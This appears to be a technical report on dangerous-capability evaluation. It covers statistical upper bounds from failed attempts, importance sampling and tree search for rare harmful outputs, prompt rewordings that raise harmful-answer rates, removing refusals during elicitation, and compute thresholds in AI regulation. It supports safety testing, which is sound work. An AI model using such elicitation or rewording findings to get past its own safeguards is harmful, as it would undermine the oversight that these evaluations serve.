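The evaluator also has to decide which AI tools the search-engine group may use. Blocking all of them, as Hong and colleagues tried to do, measures what the model adds to an internet without AI. Four of the 76 people in their internet group still reported occasionally using AI tools, but excluding them did not change the conclusions. Allowing AI summaries and older models measures what a new model adds to what people already have, which is more relevant to deciding whether to release it. But if evaluators use only that baseline, a series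 of small increases could add up to a large one that no single comparison would show.

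## Calculating an upper bound from failed attempts

Tests of a filtered model, or of any model on a very hard task, may produce only failures. An evaluator can still calculate an upper bound on how likely later attempts are to succeed. This requires a limit on the success rate of one sample and a limit on how much selection can add to that rate.

### The most that selection can add

Let p be the probability that one sample is correct. A system draws n independent samples and submits one of them. The submitted sample can be correct only if at least one of the n is correct, and the chance that all n are wrong is (1 − p)^n. Therefore

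success after selection ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ np

The second inequality holds because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. With p at 0.1% and 100 samples, the two limits are 9.5% and 10%.

The proof assumes nothing about how the system chooses, so it covers majority votes, model judges, reward models and proof checkers. A perfect verifier reaches the first limit exactly. The looser limit, np, holds even if the samples are not independent, as long as each has an overall probability p of success.

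The same argument limits how far best-of-n selection can move the distribution of outputs. A system can submit an output only if it has drawn it, so selection multiplies the probability of any output, or any set of outputs, by at most n. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution is therefore at most log n. The formula given earlier for choosing the highest score, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives a slightly lower value (3.6 rather than 4.6 for 100 samples).

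The limit on the multiplier is much more useful than the limit on the divergence. Choosing among 100 samples can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most one in 10,000. A divergence of 3.6 alone would allow the same event's probability to reach about 30%, because a distribution that changes very little on average can still change a great deal in one place. So an evaluator can't apply a tested model's bound on rare outputs to a changed model just because the divergence between them is small.

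The selection bound also applies to averages over tasks, since average coverage is lower when tasks differ in difficulty than it would be if every task had the average success rate. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) allows a comparison with current models because it ran each one four times on 69 programming tasks in which an agent has to keep building on its own code.

| Model | Success in one run | Bound for four runs | Measured for four runs |
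|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 56% | 31.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 54% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 35% | 27.5% |

The measured values are well below the bound because each model's successes are concentrated on a few tasks. However, a bound on the average doesn't limit the value for any single task.

### What a run of failures shows about p

In practice, the evaluator doesn't know p and has to limit it from the results. If p were 1%, the chance that 300 independent attempts would all fail is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. After m failures and no success, the 95% upper limit u is the value of p at which such a record would have a probability of exactly 5%:

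(1 − u)^m = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m

The 3 comes from −log 0.05, which is 2.996. For 300 failures, u is 0.99%. The 95% means that an evaluator who always uses this rule will set the limit below the true value at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that p is probably close to 1%, and p may be zero.

Putting u into the selection bound gives a limit on the success of n later attempts:

1 − (1 − u)^n = 1 − 0.05^(n/m)

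After 300 failures, the upper bound on the chance of at least one success in 100 later attempts is 1 − 0.05^(1/3), or 63%. So an evaluator who has failed 300 times can't rule out that someone else has a better than even chance of succeeding within 100 tries.

| Failures, no success | One later attempt | 10 later attempts | 100 later attempts | 1,000 later attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% | 95% | 100% |
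| 300 | 0.99% | 9.5% | 63% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3.0% | 26% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.30% | 3.0% | 26% |

If m attempts have failed and n more will follow, the 95% upper bound on the chance that any of the n succeeds is 5% when 0.05^(n/m) = 0.95. Solving for m/n gives log 0.05 / log 0.95, so the evaluator needs about 58.4 failures for each later attempt, or about 5,840 to cover 100 attempts. A 1% limit takes about 298 failures per later attempt.

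Testers therefore have to spend far more than the people whose success they want to rule out. At the $85 per run that AISI estimated for its cyber range, ten attempts cost an attacker $850. To show that the chance of any of those ten attempts succeeding is at most 5%, testers would need 584 failed runs, which cost about $50,000.

A few failures establish little about a model's success rate. In *Multi-step SWE*, 38 of the 69 tasks were not solved by any model, but each model had only four runs per task. Four failures leave an upper limit of 53% for that model's success rate on that task.

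#### Counting the failures correctly

Published limits can differ because they use different formulas. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a success rate. This interval splits the 5% error probability between its two ends, so the upper limit after m failures is 1 − 0.025^(1/m), or about 3.7/m. For 300 failures, the limit is 1.2%, compared with 0.99% for the one-sided formula.

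The limit also covers only one claim at a time. If an evaluator tests 20 tasks and wants at least 95% confidence that all 20 limits hold, a simple correction is to replace 0.05 with 0.05/20, which doubles each limit to about 6/m.

Refusals shouldn't count as failed attempts. If a model refuses 290 of 300 requests, only the other ten test its ability, and the limit from ten failures is 26%. If the scorer rejects some correct answers, the limit on p has to be divided by the true-accept rate t, the share of correct answers the scorer accepts. With t at 90%, a limit of 0.99% becomes 1.1%.

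The evaluator also has to fix the number of attempts and the rule for success before seeing results. One success in 300 attempts raises the 95% upper limit to about 1.6%, so an evaluator who drops that success as a fluke will report a limit that is too low.

### Estimating rarer events

It takes about 3 million failed attempts to show by direct sampling that p is below one in a million. Researchers have tried several ways to reduce this number, mostly when estimating how often models produce unwanted outputs.

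#### Forecasting the most dangerous prompts

Some prompts are much more likely than others to produce a given output. A developer who tests 1,000 prompts may miss a dangerous one that appears among the first 100,000 from users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) predicts this risk with extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample.

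For each test prompt, they measure the probability q that it produces the target output, then convert it to a score:

s = −log(−log q)

The score rises with q. Under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of the share of prompts that score above s is close to a straight line when s is high:

log(share above s) = b − a × s

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. The riskiest of n prompts should be near the point where the share is 1/n. Solving for that point gives

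−log q = e^(−b/a) × n^(−1/a)

so the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks as a power of the number of prompts.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of 10^−6, and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts has a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%.

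Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects, with up to 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest probability of the target output among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. In most experiments, the target was one fixed sentence, because a model's probability of producing a given sentence can be calculated without sampling.

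The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for an alternative that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. In a smaller experiment that used sampled answers instead of a fixed sentence, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

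A forecast that is too low a third of the time is an estimate, not an upper bound, so a cautious evaluator would need to add a margin based on past errors. The test and forecast prompts also came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study users who change their prompts after seeing the model's responses, and such users may find a dangerous prompt much sooner.

#### Importance sampling

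Importance sampling estimates a rare event by drawing from a different distribution in which the event is common, then correcting for the difference. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, draw outputs from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. Let P(y) be the probability of output y under the original model and R(y) its probability under the altered one. Let h(y) be 1 if the output is harmful and 0 otherwise. With k samples from the altered model, the estimate is

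p ≈ (1/k) × the sum of h(y) × P(y)/R(y) over the k samples

For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 draws and the altered model gives the same answer in 20% of draws. Each harmful sample has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. About 100 of 500 samples from the altered model will be harmful, and 100 × 0.0005/500 gives the correct rate of one in 10,000. Five hundred draws from the original model would have only a 5% chance of containing any harmful answer.

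The estimate is right on average if the altered model can produce every harmful output that the original can. But an estimate from a small sample can be far off if the altered model rarely produces some of those outputs. Suppose the harmful probability is split equally between two kinds of answer, and the altered model gives the second kind only once in 100,000 draws. In 99.5% of tests with 500 samples, the second kind never appears and the estimate is about half the true value. In the other 0.5%, it appears with a weight of 5 and makes the estimate about 100 times too high.

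A low estimate may therefore mean only that the altered model rarely fails in the same way as the original. Mixing in some draws from the original model protects against this, but only those draws can rule out a kind of answer that the altered model never gives. If none of 250 such draws gives that kind of answer, its probability can still be as high as 1.2%.

Angell and colleagues tested the method on 313 harmful requests and five open models. They compared their estimates with 10,000 direct samples per request, and found similar accuracy with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The comparison left out requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 direct samples, so it is weak evidence about the rarest events, which matter most for an upper bound. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

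#### Adding up branches of the output tree

Every possible output is a path through a tree in which each branch adds one token. Nazeri and colleagues search this tree for harmful outputs and add up their probabilities. If they find one with a probability of 0.0001 and another with 0.00003, the total probability of a harmful output is at least 0.00013. This lower bound is exact, with no sampling error, regardless of how they choose which branches to explore.

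The search can stop as soon as a partial output is harmful, because Nazeri and colleagues assume that nothing written afterwards can make it harmless. The probability of the partial output includes the probabilities of all its continuations.

In the experiments, each method could generate 1,000 tokens per test. For one prompt to Phi-4, direct sampling found nothing, and the tree search gave a lower bound of about 2 × 10^−14. The Clopper–Pearson upper limit was 26%. For a prompt to Llama 3.2 3B, the lower bound was about 4 × 10^−7 and the upper limit was 5.2%. The upper limits are high mainly because few complete answers fit in 1,000 tokens. By the formula above, the limits correspond to about 12 failures for Phi-4 and 69 for Llama.

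The tree search can show that a rare output is possible, but it can't rule one out or replace those upper limits. In principle, an evaluator could subtract the total probability of the harmless outputs from one. But only complete outputs would count, because a harmless beginning can still lead to a harmful ending, and even thousands of different long outputs usually make up a negligible share of the total probability.

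#### From unwanted outputs to rare skills

These methods measure outputs that the models could probably write easily but had been trained to avoid. Jones and colleagues usually targeted a short sentence, and Nazeri and colleagues mostly checked for a few listed words. A rare skill, such as exploiting an unfamiliar program, differs from these outputs in ways that could make each method fail.

Importance sampling needs a version of the model that succeeds often. Making a model comply more often may not help with a task it can't do, and evaluators would also need to assess any version that was much better at the task. Long outputs make the weights unstable. If the original model gives each token of a successful 1,000-token output 1.01 times the probability that the altered model does, the output's weight is 1.01^1,000, or about 21,000. Angell and colleagues tested only single-turn requests to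 models that do not reason before answering.

The tree search relies on a harmful beginning staying harmful. A later mistake can ruin a proof that begins correctly, so evaluators would have to follow each branch to the end, and the resulting lower bounds could be extremely small.

Extreme-value forecasts are perhaps the easiest to adapt, since success rates on a skill also vary across prompts. But none of these studies tested whether the highest success rates follow the same straight line. If no prompt in the test set produces a success, there are no values to fit. Before applying the method to a skill, an evaluator should try it on similar tasks where the true success rates are high enough to measure directly.

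### Milestone and expert-assisted estimates

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) tried to estimate rare skills more directly. Its milestone method divides a task into stages and starts the agent several times at each one, as if it had completed the earlier stages. The estimate for the whole task is

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

where each factor is the success rate at one stage. Where an agent failed at a stage, an expert could help. The model proposed several next actions, ranked by their probability, and the expert chose the first useful one. If the expert chose number i at a step, the estimate was multiplied by 1/(i(i + 1)).

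On one task with four milestones, both models tested failed all ten attempts at each milestone. From these 40 failures, DeepMind calculated that a complete attempt would succeed less than once in 2,700 tries. Forty failures of complete attempts would show only that the success rate is below 8.8%, at a comparable confidence level of 97.5%. Most of the difference comes from the assumption that the agent has to pass all four milestones in order.

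Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested this assumption on ten tasks that were easy enough to measure directly. They ran each complete task and each milestone 100 times. When a run counted as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the true success rate was within the milestone method's interval for nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, it was outside the interval for seven, and the estimates were usually too low because agents had found routes that the milestones left out.

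The expert-assisted estimates were too low on every task because the formula halves the estimate at each step, even when the model's first suggestion is always useful. A task of ten trivial steps therefore appears to have a success rate of one in 1,024. Underestimating is dangerous for a safety claim because it makes a capability seem further out of reach than it is.

A correct estimate of the chance that one complete attempt succeeds isn't enough to calculate the chance of success over many. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that this also depends on how much progress a failure erases. If each try at a milestone succeeds with a small probability p, and every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the chance of completing k milestones within B tries is roughly B × p^k. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the chance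 is roughly (Bp)^k/k!, which grows much faster with B.

They applied this to DeepMind's record of ten failures at each of four milestones. With 97.5% confidence, the chance of completion stays at or below 1% for at least 169 attempts if each failure erases all progress, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. For 100 attempts, the same method gives an upper limit of about 0.6% if progress is lost and about 98% if it is kept.

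These limits still assume that there is no other route to the goal, and that an agent is at least as likely to succeed from a prepared starting point as from the states it reaches by itself. Højmark and colleagues questioned both assumptions.

### What voids the bound

A limit of u per attempt applies to later attempts only if each one's probability of success stays at or below u, whatever happened before it. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that a limit on the average is not enough. Suppose a hidden flaw in the target decides whether all attempts succeed or all fail. Then 300 failures against one target provide little more evidence than a single test, and they don't limit the chance that the next target has the flaw.

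Several common changes break the condition:

- **Checked steps.** If a program can keep correct partial results, failures of complete attempts no longer limit success, as in the earlier six-step example. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) is a real case. It planned the run by measuring success on a random subset of single steps. At 99.9% success per step, unchecked runs of a million steps would succeed about once in 10^434 attempts.

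- **Feedback.** A random guess at a four-digit code is right once in 10,000 tries, so ten independent guesses succeed at most 0.1% of the time. If the lock shows which digits are correct, ten guesses are always enough. Simple right-or-wrong feedback also helps, though less.

- **New prompts.** Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests. Some changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. In one case, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in 8 million to 28%.

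- **Retrieved documents.** Without documents, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 1.5% of short factual questions. By the selection bound, even a perfect verifier would need at least 90 samples per question to match the 74% that the model reached with retrieval.

- **Fine-tuning.** Failures recorded before further training belong to a different model. For an open-weight model, the evaluator has to fine-tune it first and then count failures.

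- **Tasks unlike those tested.** One failure on each of 300 tasks drawn at random limits the average success rate for tasks of that kind to about 1%. The model may still solve one task in a hundred every time. If the evaluator chose the tasks by hand, the calculation gives no limit for other tasks.

A higher token cap, a different temperature or a better scaffold also changes p, which undermines beta-binomial forecasts as well.

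An evaluator can include many of these changes in the test by counting a complete guided search, with web access, feedback and a budget of 50 million tokens, as one attempt. If the runs are independent, 300 failures then give an upper bound of about 1% on the success rate of such a search, and the selection bound applies to repeated searches. Each search takes much more compute, so the evaluator will usually run fewer of them and get a higher bound. After 20 failed searches, the bound is 14% for success in one more search and 53% for at least one success in five more.

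## Estimating how much training compute search can replace

The bounds in the previous section apply to one model. Forecasters and regulators often compare models by training compute, because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. They need to know how much of a larger model's advantage a smaller one can make up with search. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve the model as much as search does.

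### Reading the gain off two curves

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate the gain in four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C.
2. Measure its score with the enhancement, such as search.
3. Find the compute C′ at which a model without the enhancement would reach that higher score.
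4. Divide C′ by C.

On a graph of score against the logarithm of training compute, this is the horizontal distance between the curve without search and the curve with it. Suppose a model trained with 10^24 operations scores 40% without search and 55% with it. If the score without search rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, it reaches 55% at 10^25.5 operations, so the gain is 10^1.5, or about 32. For a straight line, the formula is

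compute-equivalent gain = 10^(g/s)

where g is the improvement in points and s is the number of points that a tenfold increase in training compute adds. The same 15-point improvement would be worth a factor of 5.6 if s were 20, and 1,000 if s were 5. A very large gain may therefore mean only that extra training hardly helps on that benchmark.

Davidson and colleagues note that one could equally ask how much less compute a model with the enhancement needs to match the original score. If the curve with search rises by 15 points per tenfold increase in compute, it reaches the original 40% at 10^23 operations. Search then replaces a factor of 10 by this measure, compared with 32 when we ask how much more compute a model without search needs to match the score with search. The second measure is the usual one, and Fang and colleagues used it for their retrieval multipliers. But the first is more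 relevant to a rule that exempts small models, because it shows how small a model can be and still match one that the rule covers.

### A survey from 2023

Davidson and colleagues applied the measure to five kinds of enhancement, using scores from other papers rather than running their own experiments. Most enhancements were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. The table gives one example of each kind.

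| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Calculator, search engine and others | More than 20 on facts and mathematics | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | A tree-searching agent on programming tasks | More than 10 | About 80 times |
| Choosing solutions | A trained verifier picks from 100 answers | More than 26 | 200 times |
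| Data | Fine-tuning on the model's own checked solutions | More than 22 | Unchanged |

Many of these figures are lower bounds because the papers tested only a few model sizes. For example, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier beat a 175-billion-parameter model without one, even though the larger model took 26 times as much compute to train. Repeated sampling gave a larger gain in AlphaCode, a system for programming contests. Its 300-million-parameter model with a million samples per problem beat its 9-billion-parameter model with a thousand, a gain equivalent to more than 100 times the training compute.

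Davidson and colleagues sometimes fitted a straight line where no such pair existed. For fine-tuning on scientific text combined with a majority vote, the fit gave a gain of 1.2 million on the MATH benchmark. They considered some of these estimates implausibly high. Some of the larger models had also been trained on too little data for their size, which inflates the gain by making extra compute look less useful. Researchers may also prefer to publish benchmarks that favour their own method. The survey is good evidence that, in 2023, changes that needed little compute could matter as much as a much larger training run. Its factors don't transfer to current models, many of which already reason step by step and use tools.

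### The exchange rate between inference and training

The compute-equivalent gain leaves out inference compute, the compute used to run a trained model. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimates how much extra inference compute makes up for a given reduction in training compute. For most language tasks that don't depend on specific facts, Villalobos and Atkinson expected 10 to 100 times as much inference compute to cut training compute by a factor of about 10. For tasks the model can split into steps, 100 to 1,000 times as much might cut it by a factor of about 100.

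The largest savings came from tasks whose answers can be checked easily and reliably, such as programming and formal proofs. For these tasks, 100,000 to a million times more inference compute might reduce the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. When AlphaCode could submit only ten programs per problem, the saving levelled off at about a factor of 10, for 28 times more inference compute, which is another example of the verifier's ceiling. Villalobos and Atkinson had low confidence in their largest figures, which come from extending a fitted curve over twice the range of the data.

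Using more compute per answer to replace training compute can be attractive even at these seemingly unfavourable exchange rates, because training uses so much more compute than a single answer. By Villalobos and Atkinson's figures, training GPT-3 took 3 × 10^23 operations and generating one token takes 3 × 10^11. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each would take 3 × 10^20 operations, a thousandth of the training compute. That may be practical for someone with one important task, but not for a company answering every question from millions of people. Developers therefore have a reason to sell a version that uses little inference, and tests of that version may understate what the same weights can do with more inference.

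### An estimate from 2026

Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, looked for the same exchange in published benchmark results. He did the work as a fellow in technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence. He grouped models by training compute and found how many tokens each group needed to score 70% on the GPQA Diamond science questions. The group at about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens, and the group at about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. (These appear to be totals for the whole benchmark, so they are not comparable with the budgets per task in the section on long agent runs.)

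Ruiloba Portilla concludes that saving one order of magnitude of training compute requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference. His own figures give about 1.2, because the ratio of 1.6 million tokens to 111,300 is 14.4, which has a logarithm of 1.16. An increase of 1.4 orders of magnitude would require about 2.8 million tokens. Both values fall within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson expected, so the error doesn't invalidate his comparison with their work.

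The method adds much more uncertainty than the arithmetic does. Each group spans half an order of magnitude of training compute, so two groups whose centres are a factor of 10 apart can contain models that differ by a factor of 3 to 32. Because of this spread alone, each tenfold saving in training compute could require between 0.8 and 2.3 orders of magnitude more tokens. A smaller model also uses less compute for each token. If model size grows with the square root of training compute, using 14.4 times as many tokens with the smaller model takes only about 4.5 times as much compute.

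Release date also confounds the comparison. Newer models tend to score higher and benefit from using more tokens, partly because developers have better data and training methods. If the models in the 10^25 group are mostly newer, some of their advantage comes from those improvements, and the estimate overstates how much inference is needed to replace training compute alone. A recent small model trained on a larger model's answers would bias the estimate downward.

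At each token budget, the curves show the average of the ten highest scores. The models behind that average differ from one budget to another, so part of a rise may come from switching to models trained to reason at length. The average also depends on how many models developers have released. If scores in two groups have the same normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top ten of 100 models will average about 10 points more than the top ten of 20.

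Ruiloba Portilla's comparison of two open models from OpenAI avoids some of these problems. The company released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and the larger took nine times as much compute to train. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the same proportional increase in tokens raised its score 5.15 times as much as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, which tests agents, the smaller model gained more. The comparison suggests that inference replaces training less well on hard tasks, because if the smaller model gains less from extra tokens on them, it can make up less of its disadvantage. Ruiloba Portilla concludes the opposite, that inference replaces training best on hard, long tasks.

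### Rules based on training compute

Several laws and proposals use training compute to decide which models need oversight.

| Rule | Limit in operations | Effect above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Extra duties for models with "systemic risk" |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26, with a revenue test | Transparency duties |
| US executive order, since rescinded | 10^26 | Reporting to the government |
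| MIRI's proposed agreement | 10^22 | Declaration, approval and oversight |
| The same, for post-training | 10^23 | Prohibition |
| The same, for training | 10^24 | Prohibition |

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives two reasons why more inference could weaken rules that set a limit on training compute. Users can run a model below the limit with enough inference to match a model above it, and developers can use inference to produce training data for a better model.

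Ord illustrates the deployment argument with a model trained with 10^24 operations that uses 10,000 times more inference to perform like one trained with 10^27. At Ruiloba Portilla's rate of 1.4, those four orders of magnitude of inference would save 2.9 orders of magnitude of training, almost exactly the three in Ord's example, although Ruiloba Portilla thinks his results slightly undermine it. They disagree about how far the exchange continues before the curve levels off.

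Ruiloba Portilla found diminishing returns in every period he examined, and Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* says the exchange often works over only a few orders of magnitude. Ord accepts that performance often plateaus, although he expects companies to keep extending the useful range. But Ruiloba Portilla's data cover single benchmark runs and exclude repeated sampling with selection, the technique with the widest range in the 2023 estimates. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. The deployment argument is therefore most convincing for tasks such as software exploits, where an attacker can test many attempts, and weaker where checking is slow or unreliable.

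The cost of inference limits how widely people can use a model in this way. Ord argues that this cost would reduce the immediate impact of a new capability but do little to stop someone who needs only a few answers, for example about a chemical weapon. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, points out that the cost of reaching a given level of capability drops quickly, which weakens the limit over time. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of running one set of benchmarks at a fixed score falls by a factor of 73 a year, but other ways of averaging his data give factors from 27 to 32,000.

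Ord doesn't conclude that regulators should abandon compute limits. Larger models also benefit from inference, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the limits. But being below the limits is weaker evidence that a model is safe. Ord suggests a lower limit for models trained to use a lot of inference, or limits based on capability tests that allow a lot of inference. The EU's AI Office can already designate a model because of its capabilities, and the EU's code of practice requires developers to take inference into account. Ord says California's law does not allow a switch to limits based on capability.

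### Training the next model on search results

Ord's training argument relies on a process called iterated distillation and amplification. A developer improves a model's answers with search, trains a new model to give those answers without search, then repeats the process with the new model. His main example is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained to play Go. In each round, the network played 25,000 games against itself using Monte Carlo tree search, and further training brought its own choices of move closer to the search's choices.

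After about 1,160 rounds, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search, compared with 3,739 for the version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol. Without search, its rating was 3,055, a professional level. The network had learned much of what the search found, but search still added more than 2,000 points.

Go has an exact scorer and unlimited practice games, so success there is weak evidence for open-ended tasks. Davidson and colleagues describe an early case with language models, in which a model wrote programming puzzles and solutions, a program ran the solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the correct ones. In a related experiment, a small model learned from a larger model's solutions. Its success rate with 100 attempts rose from 7.5% to 21.5% after training on unchecked solutions, and to 38.2% after training only on checked ones. Checking the solutions therefore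 accounted for more than half of the improvement.

Ord wrote in October 2025 that no laboratory had visibly made the full cycle work for language models, and that its gains might level off after a few rounds. Ruiloba Portilla adds that models have become smaller for their training compute and that inference is cheaper, which would both reduce the cost of generating training data. This is only circumstantial evidence, because companies would also want these changes to make models cheaper for customers.

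The effect on regulation depends on what counts as training. Ord says that inference used during training counts towards the EU's limit, but the duties apply only when a company places the model on the EU market. A company could therefore improve a model internally for some time before outsiders knew. MIRI's proposed limit on post-training could restrict this improvement earlier, if it also counted the compute used to generate the samples.

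### Whether reinforcement learning adds skills

Many developers already train on search results through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For each problem, the model samples a group of answers, a verifier checks them, and training makes the correct ones more likely. If every answer in the group is wrong, the correctness reward gives the model nothing to learn from. When the model's success rate on a problem is one in 1,000, a group of 16 answers contains a correct one only 1.6% of the time.

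Researchers disagree about whether this process gives a model new skills or makes rare successes common. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after the training on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

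To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models had solved. The original model gave at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 problems, and the model trained with reinforcement learning did so for 23 of 25. They concluded that current reinforcement learning stays within what the original model can do, while training on a stronger model's answers can go beyond it.

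Experiments that control which skills a model starts with have found exceptions. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), which compared models with up to 512 attempts, reinforcement learning produced a lasting advantage when the model already had the component skills. When the model had instead memorised complete solutions, the advantage disappeared by 32 attempts. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. After training, models solved puzzles with more numbers and unfamiliar structures, though some structures remained difficult.

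*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard training rarely extends the range of problems a model can solve, because problems that require new methods produce no reward. A curriculum, which starts with easier problems, can change this. Suppose a model solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, so a round of 10,000 samples has a 1% chance of finding a solution. If training on easier problems raises the rate to one in 1,000, the next 10,000 samples will contain about ten solutions.

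Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, examined which individual tokens account for the improvement from reinforcement learning. Training had raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the original model write the answers, but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' most probable tokens differed. This replaced only about 4% of tokens and raised the success rate to 18.4%. Reinforcement learning had done more than make the original model's most probable outputs even more probable, since doing that alone gave no consistent improvement on these problems. With 256 attempts, the mixed system solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, which supports the finding that training can reduce variety.

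Results on agents better fit the view that training mostly rearranges existing skills. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) tracked 60 basic skills in command-line agents. Skills that were rare before reinforcement learning usually stayed rare, and the researchers attribute the improvement mainly to how the agents chose and combined skills. For safety purposes, new combinations of existing skills can still be new capabilities.

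### Predicting a later model from today's coverage

If reinforcement learning only made rare successes common, an evaluator could use a model's coverage with many samples as a ceiling for its later versions. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) tests this idea by training three small models to perform two operations on five-digit strings, but never both in one problem. Each model then performed the single operations almost perfectly but failed all 9,600 attempts at 150 problems that combined them.

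After the same reinforcement learning, two of the models still had a success rate of zero, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, averaged 47.6%. The likely reason, according to Qu, is that before reinforcement learning Gemma had already solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, or roughly one success in 21,000 attempts.

By the calculation in the previous section, 9,600 failures put a 95% upper limit of about 0.03% on the average success rate for the test problems. That limit was probably correct for the model Qu tested, but the rate after training was about 1,500 times higher. If a model succeeds once in 21,000 attempts on average, a test of 9,600 attempts would miss the ability almost two-thirds of the time.

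Reinforcement learning also took a model past its initial coverage when that coverage was above zero. After 100 examples of combined operations, Qwen3-1.7B solved 18% of the problems within 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning then raised its single-attempt success rate to 45%. On the benchmarks that Yue and colleagues used, by contrast, trained models solved far fewer problems in one attempt than the original models solved in 256. This may be because Qu's problems all follow the same two rules, so learning to solve one helps the model solve the others. Qu's models were very small and the task was artificial, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger models.

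Testing the component skills separately is an unreliable substitute. Some of Qu's models almost never performed one of the operations when asked for it alone, yet used it correctly in some complete solutions. After reinforcement learning, these models' success rates on the combined problems reached 17–40%.

High coverage is still a useful warning, because training may make those successes reliable. To assess what a later model might do, an evaluator should draw about as many samples as a training run would, including on easier problems of the same kind. Even zero coverage in that test doesn't rule out later success, so the evaluator should also run the reinforcement learning and measure the resulting model.

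## Writing and checking a claim that a capability is out of reach

A developer who releases a model with few safeguards often relies on a claim that the model can't do something dangerous. "This model can't break into a company network" is too vague to check, because whether it is true depends on who is trying, how often and with what tools. The developer has to specify these conditions, along with how much search, retrieval and computation can be used.

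### The parts of a checkable claim

A reader needs ten pieces of information to check such a claim. The right-hand column gives an invented example.

| Part | What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The result that counts as success | Taking over one specified test network |
| Actor | Skills, money and access to the model | One person with basic training, $100 for compute and no access to the weights |
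| Attempts | The total number of tries | Ten independent runs |
| Token budget | The limit for each try | 50 million tokens |
| Verifier | How success is checked, and what feedback the agent gets | A program checks for a takeover at the end of each run |
| Documents | What the agent can read | The live web, except published solutions |
| Scaffold | Tools, memory and division of work | One agent with a terminal and a browser |
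| Elicitation | How hard the evaluator tried | Refusals removed, prompts tuned on similar networks, no fine-tuning |
| Confidence | The limit and its statistical confidence | At most a 4.9% chance of any success, with 95% confidence |
| Expiry | A date, and events that end the claim sooner | Two months, or the release of a better scaffold or checking tool |

AISI recommends reporting the limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell whether a poor result reflects a weak model or a test that constrained it too much.

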